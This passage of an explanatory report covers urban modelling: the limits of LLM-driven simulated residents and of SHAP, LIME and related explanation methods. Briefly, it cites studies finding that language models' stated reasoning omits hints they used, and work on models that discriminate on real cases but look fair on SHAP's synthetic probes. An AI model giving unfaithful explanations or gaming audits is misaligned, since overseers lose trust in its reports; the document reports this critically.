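New York will provide a test in 2028, when the toll rises to $12. The MTA has already used its model to forecast that entries will be 15.5% lower than without a toll, compared with 13.4% at $9, and that driving will be 7.6% lower, compared with 6.4%. Both changes from the $9 toll are small. The GPS and connected-vehicle estimates of driving differ by much more than 1.2 percentage points, so driving data probably won't show which models are good. Entry data might, because the tolling system counts entries continuously. Developers of learned models have until the end of 2027 to publish rival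 forecasts.

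## Can simulated residents driven by language models be validated?

Simulations in which a language model makes each resident's decisions could also be tested on New York's 2028 toll increase. Unlike a network trained only on a city's traffic counts, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about tolls, so it can at least make a prediction about a city's first toll, though it is difficult to check whether real residents would behave as predicted.

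### How a simulated resident decides

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSociety*, describe a system that starts with a synthetic population. Each agent has a persona (age, job, income and so on), a memory of recent events, and scores for needs such as food, safety and company. When the agent is hungry, the program sends a language model a prompt with this information and asks what the agent will do. If the plan involves going out, the model chooses a type of place and how far the agent is willing to travel. An ordinary formula then picks the place:

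chance of choosing place j = (Sⱼ / Dⱼ^β) / (the sum of S / D^β over all the candidates)

Here S is a place's attractiveness, D is its distance and β sets how strongly distance deters people. With β at 2, an agent choosing between two equally attractive restaurants, one 1 km away and the other 2 km away, picks the nearer one 80% of the time. A traffic simulator moves the agent there, and the program adds what happened to the memory for later prompts.

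The system therefore combines a learned model with written rules. Its headline figure is 5 million interactions among 10,000 agents and their environment, or about 500 per agent per day. Around 466 of those 500 are requests for information from the map and traffic simulator, and only nine are messages to other agents.

Agents that follow only written rules are easier to inspect. In the Gothenburg model, modellers could look up the value drivers put on their time and change it. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) notes that modellers can trace every travel decision in a conventional traffic model to an explicit rule. A language-model agent has no value of time to look up. Modellers could offer it the same trip at different tolls and find the toll at which it stops paying, but the answer might change if they reworded the prompt.

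The advantage of language models is flexibility. Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026), in *GTA*, point out that adding a new technology or policy to a conventional simulation often requires new surveys or a lot of engineering. Their Berlin system builds personas from a national travel survey. A conventional traffic simulator calculates how long each trip would take by each means of transport, and the language model chooses which to use.

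### What the builders reported

Piao and colleagues tested AgentSociety on Hurricane Dorian, which reached the southeastern United States in 2019. They simulated 1,000 residents of Columbia, South Carolina, and compared their trips with data from SafeGraph, a company that tracks visits to places. The share of simulated residents who travelled fell from 70–90% to about 30% during the storm, then recovered. The researchers conclude that the agents can "accurately replicate human mobility behaviors". They name DeepSeek-V3 as the language model in their speed tests.

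The real and simulated curves have a similar shape, but that does not by itself validate the simulated residents. The researchers give no figure for the gap between the curves, and they fed the agents weather updates that largely determined when the dip would come. A simple rule telling most residents to stay at home during a hurricane warning would also produce a dip.

*CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) extended AgentSociety and simulated 1,000 Tokyo residents with GPT-4o-mini. The time each simulated age group spent on work, sleep and other activities closely matched Japan's 2021 time-use survey. A harder test was predicting real survey respondents' well-being on a five-level scale. On a measure where 1 is perfect, CitySim scored 0.36 and AgentSociety 0.28, but an ordinary machine-learning model trained on the respondents' activities scored 0.45.

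Bougie and Watanabe also asked GPT-4o which system's daily routines looked most human, and CitySim won most often. They acknowledge that this test is circular, because language models tend to favour text in their own style.

In Berlin, Lämmer and colleagues found that their agents reproduced how transport choice varies with socioeconomic status, but showed systematic biases in trip length and preferred means of transport.

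### An independent test

Santos, Viana and Silva (2026), in *When Plausible Is Not Realistic*, compared AgentSociety and CitySim with the recorded movements of people in Greater Paris and Shanghai. They simulated about 500 agents for 7 days in Paris and 10 in Shanghai, three times each, using the language model Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. CitySim's code isn't public, so they rebuilt it from its published description, which may have caused some of its errors.

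For Shanghai, they also compared the real sample with a second sample of 500 real people. This shows how large a gap to expect from chance alone. In the first three rows of the table, the gap is roughly the average difference between the two sets of values after each is sorted from smallest to largest.

| Shanghai, compared with 500 real people | AgentSociety | CitySim (rebuilt) | Another 500 real people |
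|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in trip length | 8.7 km | 4.0 km | 0.5 km |
| Gap in trip duration | 9.3 minutes | 19.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Gap in time spent at each place | 4.8 hours | 36.4 hours | 0.3 hours |
| Overlap of flows between large zones (1 = identical) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The first three gaps are far too large to be due to chance. AgentSociety's low score in the last row is partly due to the sample size, because 500 people are too few to map a whole city's trips. Even real people score only 0.30, so AgentSociety reaches nearly half of the achievable score.

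CitySim was better on trip length but worse on the other measures, partly because its agents stayed at home too long. Its more elaborate prompts led agents to look for bird-spotting sites when a park would have been enough. In Paris, its gap in time spent at each place averaged 30 hours across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 30 hours, so a single run would have been a poor measure of its accuracy.

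In Paris, AgentSociety's agents divided their visits between work, shops and leisure in close to the real proportions, although the order of their activities was less realistic. They also tended to visit the right areas, but often 3 to 12 hours before or after the real peak.

Some errors came from outside the language model, so a better model wouldn't fix them. Of the 223,149 places on the map of Greater Paris, 57% were benches, bicycle parking, waste baskets, recycling points or post boxes. The researchers also found that AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, whether or not it served food.

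A stronger model might fix other problems. Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. There seems to be no published retest of either system on current models, so these results don't establish the limits of the approach.

### Believable is a low bar

These two systems were tested more thoroughly than most. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that use language models to simulate interacting people, mostly on social media or in small artificial societies. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most drew conclusions from a single run, and none did the sensitivity analysis needed to show which settings affected the results.

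Even researchers who compared their results with real data often measured the wrong thing. Simulations of social media typically test how a platform's algorithm affects its users, but researchers often checked whether the agents' posts resembled real posts. A city could make the same mistake by checking that agents follow plausible daily schedules and then using them to forecast the effect of a toll.

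Larooij and Törnberg think language models probably worsen the old validation problems of agent-based models, because language models are hard to interpret and expensive to run repeatedly. Lämmer and colleagues partly answer this concern by proposing simulated residents for quick, cheap feedback on many early ideas, before anyone pays for surveys and a full model. That use is reasonable because a planner choosing which five of fifty ideas to study can tolerate large errors, but it doesn't justify using the agents' numbers to set a toll. Bougie and Watanabe likewise recommend using simulated people to complement human input, not replace it.

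### Too little variety

People with the same age, job and income still make different choices. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that examined variation found less of it among language-model agents than among people, and that the agents tend to drift towards an "average persona".

A hypothetical example shows why this matters for a toll. Suppose real drivers value a trip into the centre at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $20, and simulated drivers value it at amounts spread evenly between $8 and $12. Both groups average $10, and drivers stay away if the toll exceeds the value of their trip.

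| Toll | Real drivers who stay away | Simulated drivers who stay away |
|---|---|---|
| $7 | 35% | 0% |
| $10 | 50% | 50% |
| $13 | 65% | 100% |

A test at $10 would find the simulation perfect, but it would be badly wrong about a change of $3 in either direction.

The independent test gives mixed evidence on variety in travel. In Paris, the simulated residents' movements were more predictable than those of real people, as one would expect from agents that vary too little. But in Shanghai, AgentSociety's agents were less predictable than real people. In some Shanghai runs, a few agents moved erratically, apparently because they kept searching for types of place that the map didn't contain. In most runs, some agents barely left home. A simulation can therefore have a realistic amount of variety overall even when its individual agents behave unrealistically.

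### The wording of the prompt

The prompt acts like a set of parameters, but nobody can list all its possible values. Santos and colleagues found that the mix of habitual and exploratory travellers was unstable under the default prompts, and they suggest stating explicitly in each agent's prompt how habitual a traveller it is. Lämmer and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's unaided transport choices didn't match people's, but matched better when the prompt included personas and a few examples of real choices.

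Rewriting a prompt until the output matches the data is calibration, not validation. It can also lead to equifinality, where two prompts fit today's trips equally well but may produce different responses to a toll.

Researchers can vary the prompt wording to see whether the conclusion changes, but this is expensive. Santos and colleagues estimate that simulating 500 agents for 7 to 10 days with GPT-4o-mini would cost $130–200. Testing ten wordings with ten runs each would cost $13,000–20,000, and doing so with a million agents would cost 2,000 times as much. Prices may fall, but a conventional simulator will probably remain far cheaper to run repeatedly.

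### Whose habits do the agents have?

Larooij and Törnberg report that language models are poor at representing social groups and often produce exaggerated stereotypes. The evidence from city simulations is less clear, since CitySim matched the time use of different age groups and the Berlin agents reproduced differences by socioeconomic status. But neither result shows that agents representing disabled residents or night workers, for example, behave like those people. Bougie and Watanabe warn that CitySim has less data from which to build personas for marginalised groups, and that planners might overlook those groups' needs as a result.

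The bias also affects places. CitySim overestimated the popularity of well-known and branded places in Shibuya, a district of Tokyo, and sometimes underestimated crowds in small streets. Its builders suspect that the language model favours popular places. Such a bias would be a serious flaw in a tool for deciding where small shops need better pavements.

*An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (2026) cites research showing that survey answers from language models can differ from people's in ways that are difficult to detect. A city should therefore score simulated residents separately for each group it cares about, against data from real members of that group.

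### Models that already know what happened

A language model trained on accounts of an event can reproduce it without simulating anything. The training data of any language model from the past few years probably included accounts of Hurricane Dorian, so the test in Columbia may partly have measured recall of those accounts.

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from finance, where outcomes are exact numbers. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 share index to within 1% for dates in its training data, but made far larger errors for later dates. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites another study, in which the risk-adjusted returns of language-model trading agents fell by 51–62% after the training cut-off.

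Models recall economic data from before their training cut-off even when told to respect an earlier date, according to research cited in *Reading or Remembering?* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that larger models memorise more, so moving to a stronger model could make a test on past events less reliable.

Newspapers print share prices every day but rarely print hourly traffic counts, so a language model is less likely to have memorized the exact number of cars on a street. It may well have memorized that a storm emptied the roads or that Stockholm's congestion charge cut traffic by about a fifth, which could be enough to pass a rough test. This information is useful for forecasting the effect of a charge in another city, but it becomes a problem when researchers use Stockholm itself to measure how well the model forecasts.

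*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a way to detect whether a model has already learned the outcome it is asked to predict. The researchers give the model only a company's name and a date, and treat a low probability of answering "unknown" as a sign that it learned the outcome in training. They then test whether that memory affects its forecasts. Urban researchers could similarly ask a model how much travel fell in Columbia on a given day of the storm, without running a simulation. They could also change the names of the city and the hurricane and see whether the results change. A change wouldn't prove that the model had remembered the event, because names can also distract a model. In one finance study, trading based on a model's reading of headlines did better with company names removed, even for the period covered by the model's training data.

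### Does the stated reason explain the choice?

When an interviewer asks a simulated resident to explain an earlier choice, the model generates a new answer from the agent's stored state and surroundings. The answer isn't a record of how the model made that choice, though builders often present the ability of simulated residents to explain themselves as an advantage. Piao and colleagues, for example, interviewed their agents about why they had shared inflammatory messages online. The agents mentioned sympathy, worry and a duty to inform others, and the researchers concluded that emotion and social responsibility drive sharing.

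Research on language models in general gives reasons to doubt their explanations of their own answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always "A". This pushed the models towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 questions containing hints. When the models used a hint, they usually didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Newer models may differ, and neither study involved simulated residents.

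Researchers can test an agent's stated reason for a decision by removing the factor it cites and repeating the decision. In a constructed example, an agent faces the same trip 100 times with a $9 toll. It takes the bus 70 times and gives the high toll as its reason in 60 of those cases. Without the toll, it still takes the bus 65 times. The toll therefore accounts for about 5 of the 70 bus trips, and most of the explanations are wrong. Researchers can't repeat a real commuter's decision under identical conditions, so simulated residents are easier to study in this respect. The test requires a record of every prompt and response. The original AgentSociety didn't keep one, but Santos and colleagues added it.

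A similar caution applies to a newer AgentSociety experiment, in which six research teams tried to persuade 200 simulated residents of Beijing to travel in greener ways. The teams that most improved the agents' answers to an environmental survey also tended to cut the agents' travel emissions most. Piao and colleagues infer that stronger norms change behaviour. But the same kind of agent answered the survey and chose how to travel, so the link may only show that the language model is consistent. Even if stronger norms did change the agents' behaviour, that wouldn't show that they have the same effect on people in Beijing.

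### Tests that would be harder to pass

One good test would use a survey that nobody has published yet. Builders would give the agents answers from an earlier wave of the same survey, freeze the prompts and the language model, and forecast the new answers. As with land-use maps, they should also score a forecast of no change, which here repeats the old answers. The test is most useful if something relevant, such as bus fares, changed between the two waves.

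Another option is to forecast events that happen after the model's training. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects forecasts of economic statistics before their official release and compares them with those of professional forecasters and standard statistical models. A city could do the same with next month's traffic counts or the first weeks of a new bus lane. Forecasting the future is safer than relying on a model's official cut-off, which often differs from the real one, according to evidence cited in *Reading or Remembering?*

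Any such test should include simpler models for comparison. CitySim did worse than an ordinary learned model on well-being. In the independent test, AgentSociety's simple distance formula reproduced the most visited areas better than CitySim's more elaborate use of the language model. Language models don't always do worse, though. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared diaries from a language model with those from classical models calibrated on a household travel survey. The results were mixed, but the language model's diaries were about as realistic or more so, even though it hadn't been calibrated on that survey. Such a model could help a city with no survey of its own.

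Some builders now use language models only where rules work poorly. In *CityBehavEx*, Santos, Viana and Silva (2026) combine established models of how people move with small language models that score how well an activity suits a given person. They simulated 100,000 agents for 75 days in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, which makes repeated runs practical. They report that their results match real movements better than those of earlier language-model simulators. Those comparisons concern everyday routines, so they do not test how the agents would respond to a toll.

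## What do explanation methods compute, and what have they shown about cities?

To test a simulated commuter's claim that a toll influenced its decision, we can remove the toll and repeat the decision. Anyone who can run a learned model can test it the same way, by changing an input and running it again. Most explanation methods do this many times by a fixed rule, then summarise how the prediction changes. The rule differs between methods, so two methods can give different answers about the same model without either being wrong.

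### Shapley values

The most popular method, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee built SHAP on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction.

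In a hypothetical example, a model predicts the surface temperature of each district on a summer afternoon from its tree cover and building density. The average prediction is 30°C. For one district with few trees and many buildings, the model predicts 36°C. Given only that district's tree cover, it predicts 33°C, and given only its building density, it predicts 34°C. The credit each input gets depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

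| Order | Added by tree cover | Added by building density |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cover first | 33 − 30 = 3 | 36 − 33 = 3 |
| Building density first | 36 − 34 = 2 | 34 − 30 = 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The two values add up to the 6 degrees above average. The formula for any number of inputs is

φⱼ = sum over all S of [s! × (p − s − 1)! / p!] × (f(S with j) − f(S))

φⱼ is the Shapley value of input j, p is the number of inputs, S is any set of the other inputs, s is the size of that set, and f(S) is the prediction given only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, it is one half. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that an input that never changes the result gets nothing. Unlike Sobol indices, which divide up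 the uncertainty of a forecast, Shapley values divide up a single prediction.

A model can't run with an input missing, so to estimate a prediction from tree cover alone, SHAP fills in building densities from a set of background districts and averages the resulting predictions. The SHAP values therefore depend on which districts are in that set. If it contained only dense districts, with an average prediction of 35°C, the SHAP values for tree cover and building density would add up to 1 degree instead of 6.

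The number of input sets doubles with each added input, so a model with 15 inputs has 32,768 sets and one with 26 has about 67 million. Kernel SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets. Tree SHAP is much faster but works only on models made of decision trees. One such model is XGBoost, which adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the ones before.

The sign of a Shapley value is easy to misread. In the example, tree cover gets +2.5°C because the district has few trees, not because trees heat it. If each percentage point of tree cover lowers the prediction by 0.25°C and the district is 10 points below average, tree cover's value is −0.25 × −10, or +2.5°C. In *Explainable AI in Spatial Analysis*, the geographer Ziqi Li (2025) warns that this causes confusion when researchers map the values.

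### Slopes and curves

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) estimates how much the prediction changes when each input changes by one unit, rather than each input's share of the prediction. It makes many altered copies of one district, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. For the hot district, the result might be that each extra percentage point of tree cover lowers the predicted temperature by 0.25°C.

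LIME's user has to decide how close the altered copies should be to the original. Suppose a model's predicted temperature falls by 0.2°C for each percentage point of tree cover up to 20%, and not at all beyond that. If the copies of a district with 15% cover range evenly from 10% to 20%, LIME gives a slope of −0.2. If they range evenly from 0% to 40%, it gives −0.1. Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the copies so that this kind of regression produces Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses that weighting.

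Partial dependence shows how a model's average prediction across a city changes with one input. For tree cover, a program sets the value to 10% in every district, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the predictions, then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on to produce a curve. The average can hide differences between districts. If more trees cool a dense district by 3°C and a leafy suburb by 1°C, the curve shows 2°C of cooling. Individual conditional expectation plots, which *Understanding transit ridership in an equity context* (2022) uses alongside SHAP and LIME, show a separate curve for each case.

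Partial dependence also requires predictions for places that don't exist, such as a business district with 60% tree cover. Accumulated local effects avoid this. For each small range of tree cover, the method uses only the districts in that range and measures how the prediction changes across it. It then adds up the changes from all the ranges.

### Urban heat

*From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* (2026) used SHAP to compare how 26 predictors influenced surface temperature and UTCI, an index of how hot people feel, across 328 subzones. Surface temperature depended largely on land cover. Important inputs for UTCI included tree canopy height and sky view factor, the share of the sky visible from the ground. A city that used surface temperature maps to decide where to protect pedestrians could therefore choose the wrong streets.

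*Physiologically Active Vegetation Reverses Its Cooling Effect in Humid Urban Climates* (2025) used SHAP and accumulated local effects to explain a heat index, with contributions in degrees. The study found that vegetation can make humid cities feel hotter, probably because plants release water vapour. The researchers excluded the variables used to calculate the index from the model's inputs. Otherwise, the explanation would probably have been that the index is high where it is hot and humid, which is true by definition.

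The heat index in that study was itself the output of a model, so the study's explanation is two steps removed from measured temperatures. Both findings need to be checked with field measurements, such as heat and humidity on similar streets before and after a city plants trees on some of them.

### The smallest change that would matter

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the inputs that would change the model's answer. To find one, a program searches for the case closest to the real one for which the model gives a different answer.

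In a constructed example, a model gives each street a flood-risk score:

score = 10 + 0.5 × paved percentage + 5 × blocked drains

A street that is 60% paved with four blocked drains has a risk score of 60, and the city treats any score above 50 as high risk. Two counterfactuals would each lower the score to 50: clearing two drains, or removing paving from 20% of the street's area. If the average street is 40% paved and has two blocked drains, the Shapley values are 10 for paving and 10 for drains. These values explain why the street scores 20 points above average, while the counterfactuals are closer to a list of options for lowering its score.

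Someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change, because a drain and a square metre of paving have no common unit. Cost would be a sensible measure for a city. Someone also has to rule out impossible changes, such as moving the street uphill. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to find which inputs count for or against a classification, which can narrow the search for a counterfactual.

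### Explaining graph networks

In a graph network, a prediction for one road also depends on data from other roads, so an explanation has to cover the connections too. GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph, and a few inputs, that are enough to keep the prediction nearly the same. Formally, it maximises

H(Y) − H(Y | the part kept)

where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network's prediction Y is. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the program in effect finds the part that leaves the network least uncertain. The output is an importance score for each connection and input.

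In *Explainable Spatially-Explicit GeoAI in Urban Analytics*, Liu, Zhang and Biljecki (2024) studied 5,075 roads in Wuhan, China. They measured the share of sky, buildings, buses and other features in each of 56,560 street photographs. From these measurements, a graph network predicted which of five classes each road's taxi traffic fell into on one day in July 2021. It was right for 77.5% of the test roads. The researchers picked these roads at random, so many probably adjoined roads with known traffic.

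For the busiest class, buses (0.77), cars (0.70) and the width of road in view (0.70) had the highest scores. The researchers compared these findings with earlier studies, which agreed that wide roads and dense buildings go with heavy traffic. This is a weak check because photographs of busy roads tend to show vehicles, so the findings were very unlikely to be different. The scores also have no unit, so 0.77 can't be converted into a number of taxis.

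The same study shows how a planner might use such a model. A second network estimated the population class of 881 neighbourhoods with 59% accuracy. For one thinly populated neighbourhood, the researchers increased the share of buses, buildings, pedestrians, pavements and walls in its images by 20%, reduced the share of features such as sky and cars by 10%, and added connecting roads. The predicted population rose significantly. They rightly call the example naive, because a feature can help predict population without attracting residents.

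In England, Li, Chen and Jin (2026), in *Explaining spatial information flow in short-term traffic forecasting models*, built the explanation into the network itself. They used data for 2019 from 498 detectors on major roads. At each detector and time step, the network combines the detector's own state with that of its neighbours:

new state = (1 − ρ) × own state + ρ × neighbours' state

The network learns ρ, a number between 0 and 1 that directly shows how much it relies on data from neighbouring roads. The researchers checked ρ in two ways. They first compared it with measured traffic and found that it was higher at busier detectors and followed the daily and weekly cycles of travel. This fits the idea that conditions on one busy road affect the next. But the researchers acknowledge that the pattern could arise simply because the network calculates ρ partly from the detector's own recent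 traffic.

Then they removed the two layers that pass information between roads, separately and together, and retrained the network each time. With only one layer removed, the network was at least as accurate as before, but with both removed it was much less accurate. A layer can therefore appear to be in use when the network could do without it. Most explanations are not tested this well, and the test needed only some extra computing.

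### Location

Nearby places resemble one another, and the same input can matter more in one district than in another. Geographically weighted regression, a method from the 1990s, therefore fits a separate linear formula at each location and gives nearby observations more weight. It might estimate that an extra bathroom adds $20,000 to a house's price in one suburb and nothing in another. A later version, multiscale geographically weighted regression, lets the size of the surrounding area used in the fit differ for each input, since the effect of a school may change over a few streets and that of a motorway over many kilometres. Planners can read the coefficients directly, but each local formula is still linear.

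In *GeoShapley* (2023), Li adapted Shapley values to maps. Ordinary SHAP treats a place's two coordinates as separate players, although an easting means little without a northing. GeoShapley treats them as one player and divides each prediction into four parts:

prediction = average + effect of location + effects of the other inputs + interactions between location and those inputs

Li tested the method on artificial data for 2,500 points, generated with known formulas. The method recovered the formulas exactly when applied to them directly. Li then fitted seven models to the same data with some noise added, which limited even a perfect model to an R² of 0.975. A neural network reached 0.971, and its explanation was nearly right. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.906, but its explanation was noisy and inaccurate. An R² of 0.906 would look good in most urban studies,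 so a good score doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

Li modeled house prices around Seattle with XGBoost, using 16,581 sales from 2014 and 2015. The model had an R² of 0.908 on held-out sales. Location was the most important input, changing the predicted price by −43% to +123%. With the model's base price of about $431,000, the same house could be priced at roughly $246,000 in one place and $961,000 in another. Li also retrained the model on resampled data to see how much the explanation varied, and found that age made no clear difference for most houses over 50 years old. Resampling measures the effect of chance in the data but not the effect of omitted factors such as school quality.

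In a 2025 chapter, Li applied multiscale regression and GeoShapley to votes in 3,108 US counties and got similar maps from both. This makes it less likely that the pattern is an artifact of either method, though both could still attribute to education the effect of a related factor that neither model includes.

### Ride-hailing in Chicago and crime in Hull

Several researchers have tried to explain Chicago's ride-hailing trips, because the city publishes them. *Examining spatial heterogeneity of ridesourcing demand determinants with explainable machine learning* (2022) used XGBoost and SHAP and separated downtown, airport and neighbourhood trips, because an input might matter for one kind and not another. *Geo-SMILE* (Mohammadi and Aslansefat, 2026) reused data and a model from an earlier study by Li, with nine inputs for 795 census tracts. The model's R² was 0.79 on tracts held out of training,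 and its average error was 0.6 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.8.

Geo-SMILE works like LIME but has two parts. One replaces inputs such as residents' ages with the median. The other keeps the inputs and changes the area's location on the map, which shows how the model's prediction depends on location itself. In Chicago, the effects of trip distance, the mix of jobs and the share of young adults each had a different pattern across the city. The simple formulas it fits reproduced the model's responses well, with a weighted R² of 0.94 for inputs and 0.84 for location, but these scores don't measure whether the explanation is true of Chicago itself.

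Mohammadi and Aslansefat predicted the next month's recorded crimes in 168 small areas of Hull, an English city. Their XGBoost model had an R² of 0.895 and an average error of about five crimes per area each month. Before seeing any explanation, an expert picked the ten most relevant of the 30 inputs and marked the parts of Hull most informative about crime.

| | Number ranked highest by Geo-SMILE | Also chosen by the expert | Expected by chance |
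|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Small areas | 20 | 16 | 6.9 |

Few explanations of urban models get a test like this, and Geo-SMILE did clearly better than chance. But the test relied on one expert, whose picture of crime may come from the same police records that trained the model. If officers record more crime where they patrol, the expert and the model would both repeat that bias. The result for areas also calls for caution, because the model was just as accurate without the coordinates (an R² of 0.896) as with them (0.895). The map therefore shows how the model responds to information that didn't improve its accuracy.

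### Rules for blocked drains

Another approach is to build a model that people can follow from the start. Thakker, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Developing Smart Cities Solutions*, did this for part of a system that uses cameras to find blocked street drains. Experts at Bradford's city council had wanted to know why an earlier neural network classified an image as it did, so the researchers divided the task. Neural networks estimate how much of the picture is covered by leaves, mud, plastic or water, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Rules based on the experts' knowledge then turn these levels into "fully blocked", "partially blocked" or "no blockage". For example, mud at level 3 with leaves at level 1 means fully blocked.

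When the system gets an image wrong, staff can see which rule it applied. In one case, it classed a fully blocked drain as partially blocked after the networks had put the mud at level 1. Staff can then look at the photograph and decide whether to fix the rule or the network. They can also see that the system answers "no blockage" when no rule fits, which no test score would reveal. A city would probably prefer to send someone to look at a drain the system can't classify.

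The researchers compared the answers with experts' labels for 26 images, and 18 (69%) were right. They report an accuracy about 2 percentage points higher than a neural network alone, but a single image changes the accuracy by nearly 4 points, so the difference means little. The test suggests that using readable rules did not reduce accuracy here. The rules make only the last step readable, since nobody can follow how the networks estimate the amount of mud.

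### Choice models that planners can read

Transport planners have long used readable models to predict how people travel. A discrete-choice model gives each option a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In a constructed example, a commuter chooses between driving and the bus:

score = constant − 0.3 × cost in dollars − 0.06 × minutes

chance of driving = e^(car's score) / (e^(car's score) + e^(bus's score))

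Planners can calculate two figures they need directly from this model. An extra minute lowers the score as much as an extra 20 cents (0.06 / 0.3 = $0.20), so the value of time is $12 an hour. The elasticity is the percentage change in driving when its cost rises by 1%. For this model, it is −0.3 × cost × (1 − chance of driving). If driving costs $5 and 60% of commuters drive, the elasticity is −0.6, so a 10% rise in cost would reduce driving by about 6%.

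The weakness is that the modeller has to guess the form of the score. A neural network can learn a more complicated one, but it doesn't contain a value of time to look up. Hybrid models keep the readable part and add a network for everything else:

score = −0.3 × cost − 0.06 × minutes + N(age, household, home district, weather)

Nobody can interpret N, but the value of time is still $12 an hour, provided N doesn't take the cost or the travel time as inputs. Even then, N may learn the effect of the price indirectly, for instance if everyone in one district pays the same high toll. The weight on cost might then shrink to 0.15, and the value of time would be $24. In another kind of hybrid, a network sets the weights for each person from characteristics such as age and income, so the value of time might be $8 for a student and $20 for a manager. Planners can compare these figures with surveys.

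They can also get a value of time from an ordinary learned model by experiment. They raise the cost of a car trip by $1 and find how many minutes they must cut from it to restore the original predicted chance of driving. If the answer is five minutes, the value is again $12 an hour. But a model made of decision trees changes its predictions in steps, so a small price rise may have no effect. Unless its developers add a constraint, it may even predict that a higher toll attracts drivers.

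A readable value of time can still be wrong, as the national survey's figure was for Gothenburg. But the modellers there could see the number, and they questioned it before the charge began.

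## Where do these explanations mislead planners?

Planners use a value of time to predict what drivers will do when a price changes. Using Shapley values in the same way can mislead them, because these values describe how a model used its inputs, while the effect of a change depends on the city. Even if a model's predictions are all right and its explanation attributes much of a district's coolness to tree cover, planting trees in a hot district may not cool it.

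### Trees and density

In a constructed example, a learned model predicts the summer surface temperature of a city block in °C:

temperature = 30 + 6 × density

Density runs from −1 for a block with no buildings to 1 for a fully built one, and the average is 0. Tree cover, on the same scale, is also an input, but the model doesn't use it. In this city, tree cover is always the negative of density, so a fully built block has tree cover of −1. The model predicts 36°C for that block, 6 degrees above the average.

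SHAP has two standard forms, which differ in how they fill in a missing input. The marginal form draws it from any block in the city. Given only the tree cover, the average prediction is therefore still 30°C, so this form attributes 0 degrees to tree cover and 6 to density. The conditional form draws the missing input only from blocks with the same value for the known input. Every block with tree cover of −1 is fully built, so the tree cover alone gives a prediction of 36°C. Whichever input is added first gets all 6 degrees, so each gets 3 when SHAP averages over both orders.

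Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for the marginal form, because an input that the algorithm ignores should get no credit. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional form and treated the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues limit their claim to the algorithm's inputs and assume nothing about what causes what in the real world.

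The data can't show what trees do in this city, because other formulas fit every block equally well:

| Formula | Marginal credit (trees, density) | Conditional credit (trees, density) | Predicted cooling if the fully built block gets average tree cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 + 6 × density | 0, 6 | 3, 3 | 0°C |
| 30 + 3 × density − 3 × trees | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3°C |
| 30 − 6 × trees | 6, 0 | 3, 3 | 6°C |

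The marginal credit describes each formula correctly, but a planner needs to know which formula is true of the city. The conditional credit is the same for all three formulas because it depends only on predictions for blocks that exist. This is equifinality again, and no explanation method can remove it. *Causal Inference in Travel Demand Modeling* (2017) makes the general point that predicting how a policy will change people's travel is a causal question.

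### Related inputs

Few urban inputs duplicate each other exactly, but many are closely related. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two forms a catch-22.

With the conditional form, an input's credit depends on how many related inputs the modellers include. If they add the share of paved ground, which always matches density, three related inputs split the 6 degrees and get 2 each, even though the model uses only density among them. If distance to the river has a steady credit of 2.5 degrees, it then moves from last place to first, but neither the model nor the city has changed.

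The marginal form avoids this but tests the model on impossible places. If a model's inputs include a district's population, area and population density, SHAP may combine the population and area of one district with the density of another. The training data contained no such district, so the model's prediction for it may be nonsense, yet that prediction is included in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues also describe work showing that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates illegally on real cases but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that its explanation looks fair. A city that buys a model should therefore not accept the vendor's SHAP chart as evidence of fairness.

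Even with a single input and no correlation, a large Shapley value doesn't mean that more of the input would help. Kumar and colleagues give a formula that works as a street's footfall score:

score = 2 − (x − 1)²

Here x could be the number of cafés, in standard deviations above the average. If x follows a bell curve, the average score is 0. A street with x = 1 scores 2, so its cafés are credited with +2. But 2 is the highest possible score, and if the city adds cafés until x = 2, the score falls to 1.

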